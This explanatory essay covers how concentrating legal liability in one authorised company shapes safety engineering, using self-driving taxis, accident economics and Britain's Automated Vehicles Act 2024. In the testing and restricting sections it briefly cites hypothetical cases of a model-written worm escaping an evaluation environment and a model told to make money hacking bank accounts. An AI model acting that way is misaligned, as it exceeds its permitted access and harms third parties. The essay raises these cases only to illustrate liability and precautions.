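# How concentrating legal liability in one authorized entity shapes safety engineering

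## Three questions about who is liable

A person or company that is legally liable for harm must answer for it in law, and may have to compensate the victim, pay a fine, give up a licence or stand trial. After most road accidents, the driver is the first person to consider. When a car drives itself, there is no such obvious candidate. One company wrote the driving software, another built the car, others supplied the cameras and the maps, a taxi firm may run the vehicle, and there may be a person in the front seat. Several of them could have helped prevent a crash. AI models raise the same difficulty, often with a longer supply chain. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count seven stages between chip designers and the people who use the model.

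One option is *concentrated liability*, a rule that makes one party, chosen in advance, answer for harm that several parties could have helped prevent. Its supporters hope it will improve safety as well as speed up compensation. They reason that a company that knows it will answer for every crash should look harder for faults before it sells the system, watch the system more closely afterwards and keep it out of conditions that it handles badly. Whether companies respond this way depends a good deal on what "answer for" means.

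### What "liable" can mean

"Who is liable?" covers three separate questions: who pays the victim, who bears the cost after insurers and companies have claimed from one another, and who answers to a regulator or a criminal court.

Under Britain's rules for self-driving cars, these questions can have different answers. The Department for Transport explains in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) that when a car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victim. The insurer may then recover the money from whoever was responsible, for instance the car's producer. A company that the government has authorised for the purpose deals with the regulator, and this company may or may not be the producer. The insurer, the producer and the authorised company could therefore each be correctly called "liable" for the same crash, in different senses.

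Who pays first matters most to the injured person. The law firm Hogan Lovells writes in *The road ahead* that Britain sends victims to the insurer to spare them a long and costly claim against the manufacturer. For the engineers, who ultimately bears the cost matters more, because it may or may not be the company that could correct the software.

Regulators can act before anyone is hurt. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three ways the law can push an AI company towards safety: requirements that apply in advance, penalties for ignoring them, and damages, which a court orders as compensation after harm has occurred. A regulator can fine a company for hiding bad test results even if the product never injures anybody. Criminal law adds further pressure because a company can insure itself against damages, but insurance cannot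 keep a convicted manager out of prison.

### The basic terms

Courts use two main standards to decide whether a defendant must pay. Under *negligence*, a person is liable only for taking less than reasonable care. For example, a taxi firm must pay for a crash caused by faulty brakes if it skipped its brake inspections, but not if it inspected the brakes properly. Under *strict liability*, care is no defence. A company that stores explosives in a town must pay for neighbours' windows broken by an explosion even if it took every precaution.

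Using explosives and keeping wild animals are standard examples of abnormally dangerous activities in American law. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, could conceivably be added to the list, though they say courts are quite hesitant to lengthen it.

The choice of liability standard changes what a court examines. In a negligence case, the judge or jury examines the company's precautions, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness. Under strict liability, the victim must prove the harm and its cause, but not that the precautions were inadequate. Product liability falls between the two. The victim often doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but must show that the product was defective, which can be nearly as hard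 with complicated software.

Neither standard determines who pays when several companies contribute to the same harm. A common solution is *joint and several liability*, which lets the victim recover the full loss from any liable party. For example, if three factories poison a river and two go bankrupt, a farmer downstream can recover the whole loss from the third.

The third factory's owner would then want some of the money back. *Recourse* is the right of whoever paid the victim to recover the money from another responsible party. For example, an insurer that pays an injured pedestrian can then claim from the firm whose brakes failed. Britain's insurer-first rule, in the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, gives the insurer this right. Once the insurer and the victim have settled the amount, anyone else who was liable to the victim has the same liability to the insurer.

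Goudkamp, a legal scholar, describes the insurer's own liability to the victim as strict. But the phrase "the same liability" means that the insurer's claim against the car's producer is no easier than the victim's would have been, because the insurer still has to prove a defect or carelessness. The insurer, rather than the injured person, now has to make the difficult argument about the software. It can better afford to do so, but it can also decide that the claim isn't worth pursuing.

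*Channelling* is the strict form of concentration, in which victims may claim only from the named party and the law releases everyone else from liability. If a faulty valve causes a leak at a nuclear power station, the neighbours can claim from the operator but not from the valve's maker. The term comes from nuclear law, where the practice is nearly universal, according to *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator*, an article in the *European Energy and Environmental Law Review*.

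The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022), the current text of a 1960 treaty, releases parties other than the operator from liability almost entirely. Victims may claim only from the operator, or from its insurer where national law allows that. The operator has recourse only against an individual who meant to cause the damage or a party that expressly accepted the cost in a contract. More than one party may still have to pay, because operators liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable.

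Legislators can decide separately whether to concentrate liability in one company and whether to make it strict, meaning that it applies regardless of fault. They could make one company liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, or they could hold ten companies strictly liable together. The nuclear treaty makes only one type of defendant liable, regardless of fault, and people who cite it as a model for AI sometimes want both features and sometimes only one.

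### One crash under four rules

In a hypothetical crash, a taxi is driving itself down a wet street while its owner sits in the driving seat, doing his accounts. It turns left across a cyclist's path and breaks her leg, causing her £100,000 in losses. Investigators mainly blame the driving software, which mistook her for a reflection on the road. A camera had also fogged up, and the car maker had mounted it badly. If a court had to divide the blame among the companies, it would assign 60% to the software company, 30% to the camera supplier and 10% to the car maker.

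Suppose first that the law holds the driver liable and counts the owner as the driver, although he wasn't driving. His insurer pays the cyclist and raises his premiums. The insurer could sue the software company, but it would have to prove a defect in code it has never seen, and it decides that £100,000 does not justify a trial. Prosecutors would bring any charge of careless driving against the owner, so the software company loses nothing, even though it is best placed to correct the mistake.

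In a second country, the three makers are jointly and severally liable. The cyclist claims against the car maker because its name is on the bonnet, and she collects the full £100,000. The car maker then recovers £60,000 from the software company and £30,000 from the camera supplier. If the camera supplier were bankrupt, the car maker would bear £40,000 of the loss despite being only 10% at fault, unless national law divided the missing share between the two remaining companies. Regulators hold each maker responsible only for its own product, so no company is responsible to them for how the assembled taxi drives.

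A third country makes the software company liable to the cyclist but lets it recover part of the money from the other two makers. The cyclist doesn't have to work out which company was responsible. The software company pays her £100,000, recovers £40,000 from the other makers and bears the remaining £60,000. If this country also requires the software company to hold a licence for the taxi's driving, the regulator knows which company to contact and can order a correction or suspend the licence.

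If that third country released the other makers but changed nothing else, the software company would still pay and still hold the licence, and it would bear the whole £100,000. The camera supplier would owe the cyclist nothing, and it would owe the software company nothing unless it had accepted the cost in the supply contract. The supplier would still have its duties under product safety law, because the release in this example covers only claims for compensation.

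| Arrangement | Who pays the cyclist | Who bears the cost in the end | Who answers to a regulator or criminal court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver liable | The owner's insurer | The insurer, and the owner through his premiums | The owner |
| All makers jointly liable | Whichever maker she chooses | Software company £60,000, camera supplier £30,000, car maker £10,000 | Each maker, for its own product |
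| One company liable, with recourse | Software company | Software company £60,000, camera supplier £30,000, car maker £10,000 | Software company, for the taxi's driving |
| One company liable, all others released | Software company | Software company £100,000, unless a contract shifts part of it | Software company, for the taxi's driving |

Joint liability and a single payer with recourse split the damages the same way in the end, at least while everyone is solvent. They differ in how much the cyclist has to find out and in whether the regulator has one company to deal with. So if the single payer is more careful than the joint makers were, the final split cannot be the whole reason.

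Contracts can also make channelling resemble recourse. If the camera supplier agrees to repay 30% of any damages, the software company's £100,000 falls to £70,000. The supplier's share then depends on bargaining power rather than on a court's view of the blame. A large software company may well get such a promise from a small supplier, but a start-up that buys its cameras from a much larger supplier probably won't.

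### Testing, monitoring and restricting

A company that expects to bear such costs, or to lose such a licence, can buy more insurance or raise its prices, but neither makes the system safer. It can also change the engineering by testing the system before release, monitoring it in use, or restricting what it may do.

*Testing before release* means finding out how a system behaves, and how it fails, before the public encounters it. The taxi's software company might simulate ten thousand left turns past cyclists, many of them on wet roads at dusk, and repeat the worst cases on a closed track. In an evaluation of an AI model for dangerous capabilities, researchers try to get the model to do something harmful under controlled conditions, such as writing a computer worm. In one of Van der Merwe and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a worm written during such an evaluation escapes the test environment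 and damages millions of machines. Testing can therefore cause harm itself, and a liability rule that takes effect only at release would not cover it.

*Monitoring in use* means watching the released system for faults, near misses and misuse. The Department for Transport expects self-driving cars to record, among other things, when they start and stop driving themselves, begin an emergency manoeuvre and detect a collision. A company that reads those records across its taxi fleet may notice that its cars keep swerving at one junction before anyone is hurt there. An AI developer can search the logs of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, for attempts to access computers without permission.

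*Restricting* means limiting where, when or for what purpose the system may act. A car's *operating limits* are the places and conditions in which it may drive itself; engineers call them the operational design domain. The taxi's software could prevent it from starting in heavy rain or outside a mapped part of the city. Limits on AI models more often concern actions. In another hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues, a user tells a model to make money and the model hacks into bank accounts. A developer could guard against that by denying the model access to banking systems, or by requiring a person's approval before it moves money.

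These measures burden a company in different ways. Testing delays the launch, monitoring requires staff for as long as the system is in use, and restrictions reduce the number of trips the company can provide or customers it can serve. A liability rule could easily lead a company to do a lot of one and very little of another, which is a reason to track them separately.

### Three designs

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every authorised vehicle to have an *authorised self-driving entity*, the company responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally by itself. That company is accountable mainly to the regulator. The government was still working out the detailed rules of this scheme when it called for evidence in December 2025.

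The EU's revised product liability directive (Council of the European Union, 2024) counts software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for damage caused by defects. Other companies in the supply chain are sometimes liable alongside the manufacturer. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than originally set (Official Journal of the European Union, *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2026).

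Liability rules for frontier AI are still mostly proposals. These would divide liability between the *developer*, the company that trains a model and decides how to release it, and the *deployer*, the company or person that uses the model in a product, service or workplace. Politicians remain far apart on them. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament split in October 2026 over whether to bring back an AI liability directive that the European Commission had withdrawn the year before.

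## The economic case for one liable company

The argument for naming one company comes from the economics of accidents, a field that the Yale law professor Guido Calabresi helped to found in the 1960s. Posner (2005) writes in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* that economists had previously asked only how best to compensate accident victims. Calabresi and the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that the law also affects how people behave before an accident. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Calabresi took it as an axiom that accident law should mainly reduce the combined costs of accidents and of avoiding them.

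### What the law should minimise

Economists usually write the sum of precaution spending and expected harm as x + p(x)L, where x is the amount a company spends on precautions, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and L is the loss if the accident happens. More spending lowers the probability, but each extra pound lowers it by less than the one before. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes h instead of L and defines the best level of precaution as the one that minimizes the sum. Some accidents will still happen at that level.

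Suppose an accident involving a self-driving taxi service would cause £2m of harm, and the software company can choose between three levels of testing.

| Testing | Cost of testing, x | Risk of accident, p(x) | Expected harm, p(x)L | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 5% | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Basic | £20,000 | 2% | £40,000 | £60,000 |
| Thorough | £60,000 | 1.5% | £30,000 | £90,000 |

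Basic testing is best. Thorough testing would make the taxis safer still, but the company would spend another £40,000 to prevent £10,000 of expected harm.

If the company must pay for all the harm, its expected costs are those in the last column, so it chooses basic testing without a court ordering it to. If it pays for only a quarter of the harm, it expects to lose £25,000 without testing and £30,000 with basic testing (£20,000 for the tests and £10,000 in damages). It therefore does no testing, which saves the company £5,000 but raises total costs by £40,000.

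A company minimizing its own costs takes a precaution only if the precaution costs less than the company's share of the harm prevented. Basic testing costs £20,000 and prevents £60,000 of expected harm, so the company tests only if its share exceeds one third. Too much liability can also distort the decision. A company that had to pay more than four times the harm would choose thorough testing, even though the extra testing costs more than the extra harm it prevents.

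The threshold weakens the case for concentration somewhat. A software company that bears 60% of the harm, as in the cyclist's case under joint liability, already has enough reason to do basic testing. Raising its share to 100% matters for precautions whose benefits barely exceed their cost. For example, a company would have a financial reason to fund a £50,000 monitoring team that prevented £60,000 of expected harm only if it bore more than five sixths of that harm.

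The formula also leaves out the cost of running the legal system. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and litigants use up at least a dollar for every dollar victims receive. A rule that spares a court from dividing blame among three companies could therefore save money even if none of them changed its engineering.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Calabresi proposed that the cost of accidents should fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can reduce the combined cost of accidents and precautions most cheaply. In the thought experiment he used to define the term, the cost of accidents first falls on someone picked arbitrarily, and the cheapest cost avoider is whoever that person would find it most worthwhile to pay to behave differently.

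In the taxi example, an operator that runs the vehicles could also spend £5,000 on maintenance, such as cleaning and realigning the cameras. After basic testing, maintenance would cut the remaining risk from 2% to 1.5%, preventing £10,000 of expected harm. If the cyclist's insurer initially bore the accident costs, it could gain £40,000 by paying for the testing and £5,000 by paying for the maintenance. The software company is therefore the cheapest cost avoider, although the operator's precaution costs less.

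Calabresi and Hirschoff's *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), translated into Spanish as *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, proposed a way for courts to use the idea. In a negligence case, the judge or jury weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented. Under their test, the court decides only which party was best placed to do that weighing and act on the result. They thought this would usually be easier, because the court could compare what each party knew and what choices it had without putting a figure on the costs.

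Calabresi and Hirschoff gave the example of a product that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. A warning is of little use to people who can't tell whether they are the one in danger. Over time, the manufacturer can develop a safer product or a test that identifies the vulnerable users, even if it seems equally helpless at first. A software company that can rewrite its code is in a similar position when the passenger can only decide whether to get in. Calabresi and Hirschoff did not hold manufacturers responsible for everything, though. They argued that someone who drives a lawnmower along the pavement is better placed than the manufacturer to judge whether the trip is worth the risk.

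They also acknowledged that the party best able to judge a risk is not always the one best able to act on it. A software company may know which camera fault causes taxis to fail to detect cyclists, while only the operator can take the affected taxis off the road. The court would then have to compare the software company's better knowledge with the operator's greater ability to act.

Shavell's more basic reservation is that the idea of a least-cost avoider assumes either party could prevent the accident alone with a single precaution. That isn't true of the taxis. Testing alone brings the total expected cost to £60,000, and adding maintenance lowers it to £55,000, so both companies should act. Identifying the least-cost avoider shows whose inaction would be most expensive, but the other company's precautions can still be worth taking.

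Even when one precaution is enough, the companies may not know who should take it. In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) studied accidents that either of two parties could prevent. Neither party knows the other's costs, and a court decides afterwards who could have prevented the accident more cheaply. Each takes too little care, partly because one party's precautions also reduce the other's expected liability. Naming the liable company in advance removes uncertainty about the court's decision. But Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa found that placing all the liability on one party is not necessarily best. They preferred fines for breaking safety rules, which give each party a reason to take care whether or not an accident follows.

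### Care and activity

The table alone gives no reason to make concentrated liability strict. Suppose a court treats basic testing as reasonable care and can tell whether the company did it. Under negligence, the company can spend £20,000 on testing and owe nothing, or skip the tests and expect to pay £100,000, so it tests, as it would under strict liability.

In practice, courts can't see every precaution. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. For a software company, it might be how persistently engineers search for rare failures beyond running the standard tests. Courts can't require effort they can't observe, so under negligence the company gains nothing by paying for it. Under strict liability, the company saves damages whenever the extra effort prevents an accident, whether or not a court could have observed that effort.

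The second difference is in how much of a risky activity a company undertakes. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) separates the *level of care*, such as how cautiously someone drives, from the *level of activity*, such as how many miles they drive. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing for accidents and so has no financial reason to consider the harm that one more trip might cause. In the paper's example of competing taxi firms, fares under negligence are too low because they don't cover the harm that careful drivers still cause to pedestrians. Strict liability adds the cost of that harm to the fare, so people take fewer taxis.

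Strict liability also gives the software company a reason to limit when its taxis operate. Suppose the £2m accident could happen, with the same probabilities, on a night service worth £50,000 to the company before it pays for tests or damages. With basic testing, the service has a total expected cost of £60,000, which is more than it is worth. Under negligence, the company would run it anyway and keep £30,000 after paying for the tests. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose £10,000, so it would do better to keep the taxis off the road at night. This incentive would disappear if the law named one company but held it liable only for carelessness.

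Courts generally apply strict liability only to activities that are uncommon as well as dangerous, which counts against applying it to driving. Shavell (2018) criticises the requirement that the activity be uncommon in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*.

Strict liability has a weakness too, because it does not control how often potential victims expose themselves to danger. Shavell proved in 1980 that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can give both injurers and victims the right incentives. Each side would have to bear the whole loss to choose the right level of activity, and they can't both bear it. He still considered strict liability better where injurers' level of activity matters more than victims'.

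Posner complains that Calabresi dismissed negligence as "absurd" without studying how it worked in practice, and points to later research suggesting that it does deter accidents. The benefit of concentrated strict liability is therefore whatever care it adds beyond what companies would take under negligence.

### Why sharing the cost weakens incentives

When several companies jointly produce a system, it is difficult to make each of them bear the whole loss. This is known as the *team problem*, and Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, gave it its standard treatment. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) starts with several people who each choose how hard to work. Their joint output is visible, but their individual effort is not. A member who receives only part of the output has too little reason to make an extra effort, because colleagues collect some of the benefit.

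If a court can see a crash but not the care each of two companies took to prevent it, it can't base their shares of the damages on that care. Each company should keep spending on prevention until another pound prevents only one pound of expected harm. A company that bears half the harm stops earlier, when another pound prevents two pounds of expected harm and so saves the company one pound in damages. For both to spend the right amount, each would have to bear 100% of the harm, but shares of a single payment can't add up to 200%.

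Dividing the damages works a little more easily in the taxi example because each company has a simple choice. Assume that maintenance removes half a percentage point of risk whether or not the software company tests. The operator will pay £5,000 to prevent £10,000 of expected harm if its share of the damages exceeds one half, and the software company will test if its share exceeds one third. Both would therefore act if the operator were liable for 60% of the harm and the software company for 40%. If maintenance cost £8,000, it would still be worth doing, but the operator would need a share above 80%. That would leave the software company with less than 20%, so no division of the damages would lead both to act.

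One remedy is to make each company pay the full £2m, with the victim receiving one payment and the state keeping the other. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, summarises Holmström's result that a contract can get the best effort from every member if the payments don't have to add up to the team's output. Rasmusen adds that this generally fails when members dislike risk, as a small supplier facing a £2m bill probably would.

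*Joint Production in Teams* derives a condition under which payments that add up to the total can also produce efficient effort. The team's output must have enough separately observable parts, which means at least three for two companies that each make one choice. A crash is only one observation, but a taxi's records might also show camera faults, emergency braking and software errors separately, which would weaken the case for placing the whole cost on one company.

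Concentrating liability in one company deals with the team problem by preserving that company's incentive to reduce risk and giving up the other's. Suppose the law makes the software company pay the full £2m and releases the operator. The software company tests, but the operator skips maintenance because it would cost £5,000 and save the operator nothing in damages. The risk stays at 2%, and the total expected cost is £60,000 instead of £55,000.

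That £5,000 loss is small compared with the £40,000 lost when the software company skips testing. If legislators could give a full incentive to either the operator or the software company, but not both, they should choose the software company, because in this example testing prevents six times as much harm as maintenance. If the operator controlled the larger risk, naming the software company as the liable entity would lose more money than naming the operator.

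### What a contract can restore

The software company now has a reason to pay for the operator's maintenance, because the work would save it £10,000 in expected damages. It could offer the operator £7,000. The operator would make £2,000 after spending £5,000 on the work, and the software company would come out £3,000 ahead. Other prices between £5,000 and £10,000 would also benefit both companies.

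The software company can pay for maintenance only if it can check that the work was done. It might be cheaper to have a clause that makes the operator repay the damages only if its records show, after a crash, that it skipped the work. An operator that skipped maintenance to save £5,000 would then face a 2% chance of repaying £2m, an expected cost of £40,000. The software company would still bear the whole loss whenever the operator had done the maintenance, so it would still have a reason to test.

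A clause that made the operator repay a fixed share of any damages would need no maintenance records, but it would bring back the team problem. The operator would maintain the taxis if it had to repay more than half. But if it had to repay more than two thirds, the software company would bear less than one third and would stop testing.

Maintenance produces a net gain of only £5,000, so the two companies won't sign a contract if negotiating it and checking compliance would cost more than that. A software company might keep those costs low enough with one firm that runs a large fleet, but not with thousands of private owners. The threat of repayment also works only if the operator has enough money to repay. An operator with just £200,000 to lose would face an expected penalty of £4,000 for skipping maintenance, which is less than the work costs.

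Contracting with strangers is even harder. Shavell's 1980 model excludes private bargains around the liability rule because injurers could hardly reach an agreement with every potential victim. The software company can negotiate contract terms with its operator and suppliers, but not with the driver of the van behind the taxi.

### The five premises

The case for concentrated liability therefore depends on five premises. If they all hold, the total expected cost should be lower when one company is liable for the harm than when several share liability. The fifth premise matters most under channelling, which leaves the named company little recourse against a careless operator.

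1. The named company controls the main risks. In the taxi example, it can remove three percentage points of risk and the operator only half a point. When the balance of control changes from one accident to the next, as it may when many firms adapt the same AI model, legislators who choose one company in advance will sometimes choose the wrong one.

2. It keeps that control throughout the system's life. A company can test before it sells anything, but monitoring and restricting a system require access to it afterwards. An owner who refuses updates or alters the software can leave the company liable for risks that it no longer controls.

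3. It can pay. A £2m liability gives the company its full incentive only if it really stands to lose £2m. A company with £500,000 to lose bears at most a quarter of the harm and is back to doing no testing, a problem that economists describe by calling it *judgment-proof*.

4. Liability makes the company look for faults. The table assumes that the company already knows how much risk each kind of testing would remove, whereas a real company often has to investigate before it can know. It may prefer not to investigate if a claimant or prosecutor could later use the results against it.

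5. The parties that the law releases remain almost as careful as before, or the named company can secure their care by contract. An operator may maintain its taxis anyway because a broken taxi earns no fares. But where the released parties are too numerous to check, or powerful enough to refuse the terms, their care may fall and no contract will make up for it.

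## The authorised self-driving entity in British law

Most British driving offences apply to the person at the wheel. When software does the driving, there may be nobody for a court to convict. The government therefore asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law, to propose new rules. Their joint report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), followed three consultations and recommended that each self-driving vehicle should have one company that answers to a regulator for how the vehicle drives. Parliament adopted most of the plan in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

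British law concentrates liability to the regulator in one company, the authorised self-driving entity, but not liability for damages, because motor insurers still pay injured people first.

### What counts as self-driving

The entity's responsibility depends on a test in section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. To pass, a vehicle must have a feature intended to let it travel autonomously, and must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A car that steers itself along a motorway while its driver watches the road therefore isn't travelling autonomously.

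"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The transport secretary judges both for particular places and circumstances, so a car could pass for motorways but fail for city centres.

A vehicle commits a *traffic infraction* if, while driving itself, it does something that would be an offence or bring a penalty charge if a person were in control. The Act assumes that nobody can prove anything about this imaginary driver's state of mind, so an offence that requires intent would not count. Speeding counts because a driver can commit it without meaning to. Careless driving should count too, because courts judge it against the standard of a competent and careful driver.

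### Why one company, and which one

Section 6 requires an authorised vehicle to have, "at all times", an entity with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. Keeping it passing adds considerably to the entity's work, because software that was adequate on the day of sale may become inadequate. This could happen if a council changes a speed limit and the car's map still shows the old one.

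The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission expected many kinds of organisation to work together on self-driving vehicles. They wanted one of these organisations on the register as the "first point of reference in the event of problems", whatever the organisations arranged among themselves, and thought this crucial to enforcement. If a regulator had to establish whether the camera, the map or the driving software was at fault before it knew which company to contact, other cars would repeat the mistake in the meantime.

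The Commissions also widened the role. In their consultations they called the company the "automated driving system entity", but they later changed the name because the company would be responsible for the whole vehicle, not only the driving system. If a car maker mounts a camera badly and the car fails to detect a cyclist, the entity has to deal with the problem, even if it is a software company that had no part in mounting the camera.

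The Act doesn't specify which kind of company should take the role. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission explain in the summary of their report that it could be a car maker, a software developer or a partnership between the two. The entity is whoever puts the vehicle forward for authorisation, but the Commissions added that it must have been closely involved in assessing the vehicle's safety. It must also vouch for the information it gives the regulator, which rules out a company that only lends its name.

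Calabresi and Hirschoff would have left this choice to a court. In Britain the companies make it, subject to the regulator's approval. They probably know better than Parliament who can change the software, but the choice may also depend on their bargaining power. A large software supplier could insist that a small car maker take the role, leaving the car maker responsible for code it cannot read or change.

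The main safeguard is the regulator's power to reject an applicant. Section 6 requires the transport secretary to set rules aimed at ensuring that the entity is of good repute, has good financial standing and can competently carry out its duties. A car maker with no contractual right to software updates should have trouble showing competence, though much depends on how strictly officials apply the rules.

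The requirements for good repute and financial standing resemble those for bus and lorry operators. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission suggested that the entity should have enough money to respond to improvement notices, pay fines and organise a recall. Some respondents feared that this would shut out smaller companies. Oxbotica, a developer of self-driving software, proposed insurance instead, and the Commissions agreed that suitable insurance could be enough.

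The Commissions did not include compensation for injured people in their list of costs, presumably because they expected motor insurers to pay it. An entity could therefore have enough money for a recall but not enough to reimburse insurers after a long series of crashes.

A company that gives up the role can still face notices and fines over events that happened while it was the authorised entity, because the Act treats it for those purposes as if it still held the role. This helps only if the company still exists and has money.

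### The person in the driving seat

The *user-in-charge* is a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but isn't doing so, while a self-driving feature authorised for this kind of use is switched on. Under section 47, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives, so they are not guilty if it runs a red light.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission based this immunity on research into attention. People find it harder to monitor a task passively than to do it themselves, and once their minds have wandered they are slow to respond to danger. The Commissions concluded that the law shouldn't blame users for failing to notice a problem. They also rejected suggestions that users should have to react unprompted to a burst tyre or an ambulance siren, since someone who has been told not to watch the road may miss either.

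The immunity can continue briefly after the user takes over. In the Commissions' example, a car turns the wrong way into a one-way street and the user takes control too late to avoid a collision. The user isn't guilty of an offence that resulted from the car's mistake, unless they also contributed to it by driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver.

Section 48 removes the immunity in four situations:

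- The car has asked the user to take over, and the time allowed for doing so has run out. The Act calls this request a *transition demand*. The user keeps the immunity if the offence happens because the car itself fails to deal safely with the missed handover, as its authorisation requires.
- The user leaves the car parked or stopped in an illegal position.
- The car enters or stays on a road without someone paying the toll or charge.
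- The user has deliberately interfered with the equipment so that the car drives itself outside its authorised places or circumstances, or knows that someone else has.

The transition demand is the exception most likely to cause disputes. The Commissions cited reviews suggesting that ten seconds may be enough for a person to take over, but said the time needed depends on many factors. In court, users who rely on the immunity must prove that they were in charge at the time and, in most cases, that the handover period hadn't ended. They will often need the car's records to prove this.

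For most other purposes, the user-in-charge is still the driver. McCormick (2022), in *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report*, gives arranging insurance and checking loads as examples of the remaining duties. The Act also makes it an offence to use an automated vehicle if its dangerous state would have been obvious to a competent and careful user when the self-driving feature was switched on. A user who sets off with a visibly loose wheel could face up to two years in prison, or life if somebody dies as a result.

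Users aren't liable for the driving, which they don't control, but they can still be punished for bad loading or obvious defects. This reduces the risk that people released from liability will become careless. The Act also extends the existing offence of tampering with a vehicle to cover self-driving software, which gives the entity some protection against owners who alter a system it remains responsible for.

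### Cars with nobody in charge

Some cars won't need anyone in the driving seat. The transport secretary must state in each authorisation whether a feature requires a user-in-charge. If it doesn't, the people inside are passengers, and a *licensed operator* must oversee the journey.

The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission expected most operators to employ staff in a remote centre. These staff wouldn't have to watch the road continuously, but would respond when a car broke down, had a collision or met something it couldn't handle. The entity is responsible for the vehicle throughout its authorised life, whereas the operator is responsible only for the journeys it oversees. One company can hold both roles.

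Licensed operators must meet the same broad requirements of repute, finances and competence as authorised self-driving entities. It is an offence to run a car on public roads without either a person able to take control or a licensed operator overseeing an authorised self-driving feature. If the car kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

The entity and the operator can both contribute to a traffic infraction. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the entity avoids a notice or fine only if the infraction was "wholly caused" by the operator's failure to follow its licensing rules. Suppose an operator ignores an alert about a fogged camera, the software continues driving when it should have refused, and the car goes through a red light. Because the operator's failure was only part of the cause, the regulator could fine the entity for the red light and the operator for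 ignoring the alert.

These fines go to the government, so they don't have to add up to the victim's loss. The regulator can therefore raise the entity's fine without reducing the operator's, which avoids Holmström's team problem. Each could face a penalty large enough to justify every worthwhile precaution if the maximum fine is high enough, but the Act leaves that maximum to later regulations.

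### Why a regulator instead of a criminal court

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission decided not to recommend prosecuting the company in the driver's place for bad driving, partly on practical grounds. They described criminal enforcement as potentially expensive, slow and uncertain, and thought a regulator could respond faster and more in proportion to the breach. Of the 68 respondents who answered the question about regulatory sanctions, 58 supported the full set and one opposed it.

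According to the Law Society of Scotland's *Rules of the driverless road*, the Law Commissions thought that simply transferring the driver's criminal liability to the company could stifle innovation, and that harsh penalties might encourage cover-ups. They preferred a culture in which companies learn from mistakes.

A speeding case shows how they expected this to work. A camera photographs a car doing 37 miles an hour in a 30 zone, and the police write to its registered keeper, who replies that the car was driving itself. If the software seems to be at fault, the police pass the case to the regulator, which asks the entity how it happened. The entity wouldn't automatically receive a fixed fine, as a human driver would. That makes sense for software, because every car with the same code may have the same fault, and correcting all of them matters far more than collecting £130.

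The Commissions suspected that most infractions would come from missed road signs and out-of-date maps. They did not expect companies to report many infractions themselves, at least initially, because a car often can't detect that its own programming is wrong. The regulator would depend heavily on police and local authorities, so someone outside the company would often have to notice the mistake.

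The case for prosecution is strongest when someone dies. Respondents told the Commissions, in a separate discussion of safety standards, that the public doesn't simply accept deaths caused by bad drivers and strongly wants such driving criminalised. Under the Act, a company whose software kills a pedestrian could lose its authorisation without being convicted of dangerous driving. People who hide safety information from the regulator can still go to prison.

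### What the regulator can do

The Act gives these powers to the transport secretary, who can use them through government agencies.

| Sanction | When the regulator can use it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the authorisation | The entity agrees; or the vehicle has breached a requirement, committed a traffic infraction or stopped passing the self-driving test in all its authorised conditions | Changes the terms, for example by removing a type of road |
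| Suspending the authorisation | On the same grounds, or while investigating a suspicion that one of them applies | Stops the vehicle from legally driving itself for a time |
| Withdrawing the authorisation | On the same grounds as varying it | Ends permission for the vehicle to drive itself |
| Compliance notice | After a breach of a requirement or a traffic infraction | Orders the company to act, or to stop doing something, so that the problem is less likely to recur |
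| Redress notice | After a breach or infraction that caused road users loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance | Orders the company to put things right or compensate for them |
| Fine | After a breach or infraction, or when a company ignores a notice | Takes money from the company, with a possible daily addition if it continues to break a requirement or ignore a notice |

The regulator can use any of these powers without proving carelessness. One traffic infraction is enough for a fine or even, in principle, withdrawal of authorisation. This resembles strict liability in that the entity can't defeat the case by showing that it tested the software thoroughly. But the regulator chooses whether to act and how severely, so good testing may still earn the entity lighter treatment.

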